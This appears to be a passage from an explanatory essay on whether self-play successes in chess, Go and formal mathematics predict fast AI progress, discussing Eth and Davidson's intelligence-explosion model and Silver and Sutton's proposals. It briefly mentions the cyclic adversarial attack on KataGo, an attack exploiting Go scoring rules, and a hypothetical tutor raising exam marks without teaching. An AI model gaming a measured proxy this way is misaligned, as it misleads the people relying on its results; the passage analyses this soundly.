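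Go might also give a different value of r from chess. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing needed to train a Go program to a given strength halved every four months. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, Stockfish's efficiency took about 19 months to double. The Go estimate is rougher, covers a short period, and measures training instead of play. It also lacks a matching measure of research effort, so it can't be used to calculate r.

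Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which builds on this model, gives a probability of about 60 per cent that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It describes its analysis as necessarily speculative, with results that depend heavily on guesswork.

### Where games differ from open-ended work

A computer can play out any line of moves in chess or Go without error, because the rules are exact. AlphaGo Zero's training depended on this, because its search had to know what position each move would produce. In a field without exact rules, the system would have to learn a model of how the world responds. Silver and Sutton propose such models, but a search that relies on a flawed one can choose plans that fail in reality. KataGo was vulnerable to the cyclic attack even though it had a perfect simulator.

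Simulated games also take very little time. Each of AlphaGo Zero's first 1.6 million games took about a minute. If each game were instead a week-long laboratory experiment, and researchers could run 10,000 at once, 1.6 million would take about three years. Human examples that saved DeepMind less than a day would then save three years of work. The forecast of a slowdown beyond human level is much more plausible in such a field, and the case for discarding human examples is much weaker.

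The result of a game is unambiguous, so self-play needs no human judge. Silver and Sutton recognise that human ratings would again limit a system to human judgement, because it can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue. They would use measurements instead, such as exam results for a language tutor, and let users' feedback adjust how the system combines them. But winning is the whole aim of a game, while a tutor could raise exam marks without teaching someone to hold a conversation. Even in Go, the first attack on KataGo succeeded by exploiting a detail of the scoring rules.

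Silver and Sutton concede that self-play programs didn't move from closed problems to open-ended ones. Their strongest recent example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more using a proof-checking system. Formal mathematics is far more varied than a board game, but it also has exact rules and results that a computer can check. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for fields where a computer can check the answer, but little evidence about other fields.

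The nearby ceiling on chess performance can make progress beyond human level look slower than it is, and may also lower the estimate of r. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect a limit just above human level in AI research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 took close to 10^26 to train, which suggests that training could become far more efficient. Go has almost no draws, so it is a better guide than chess to a field with that much room for improvement.
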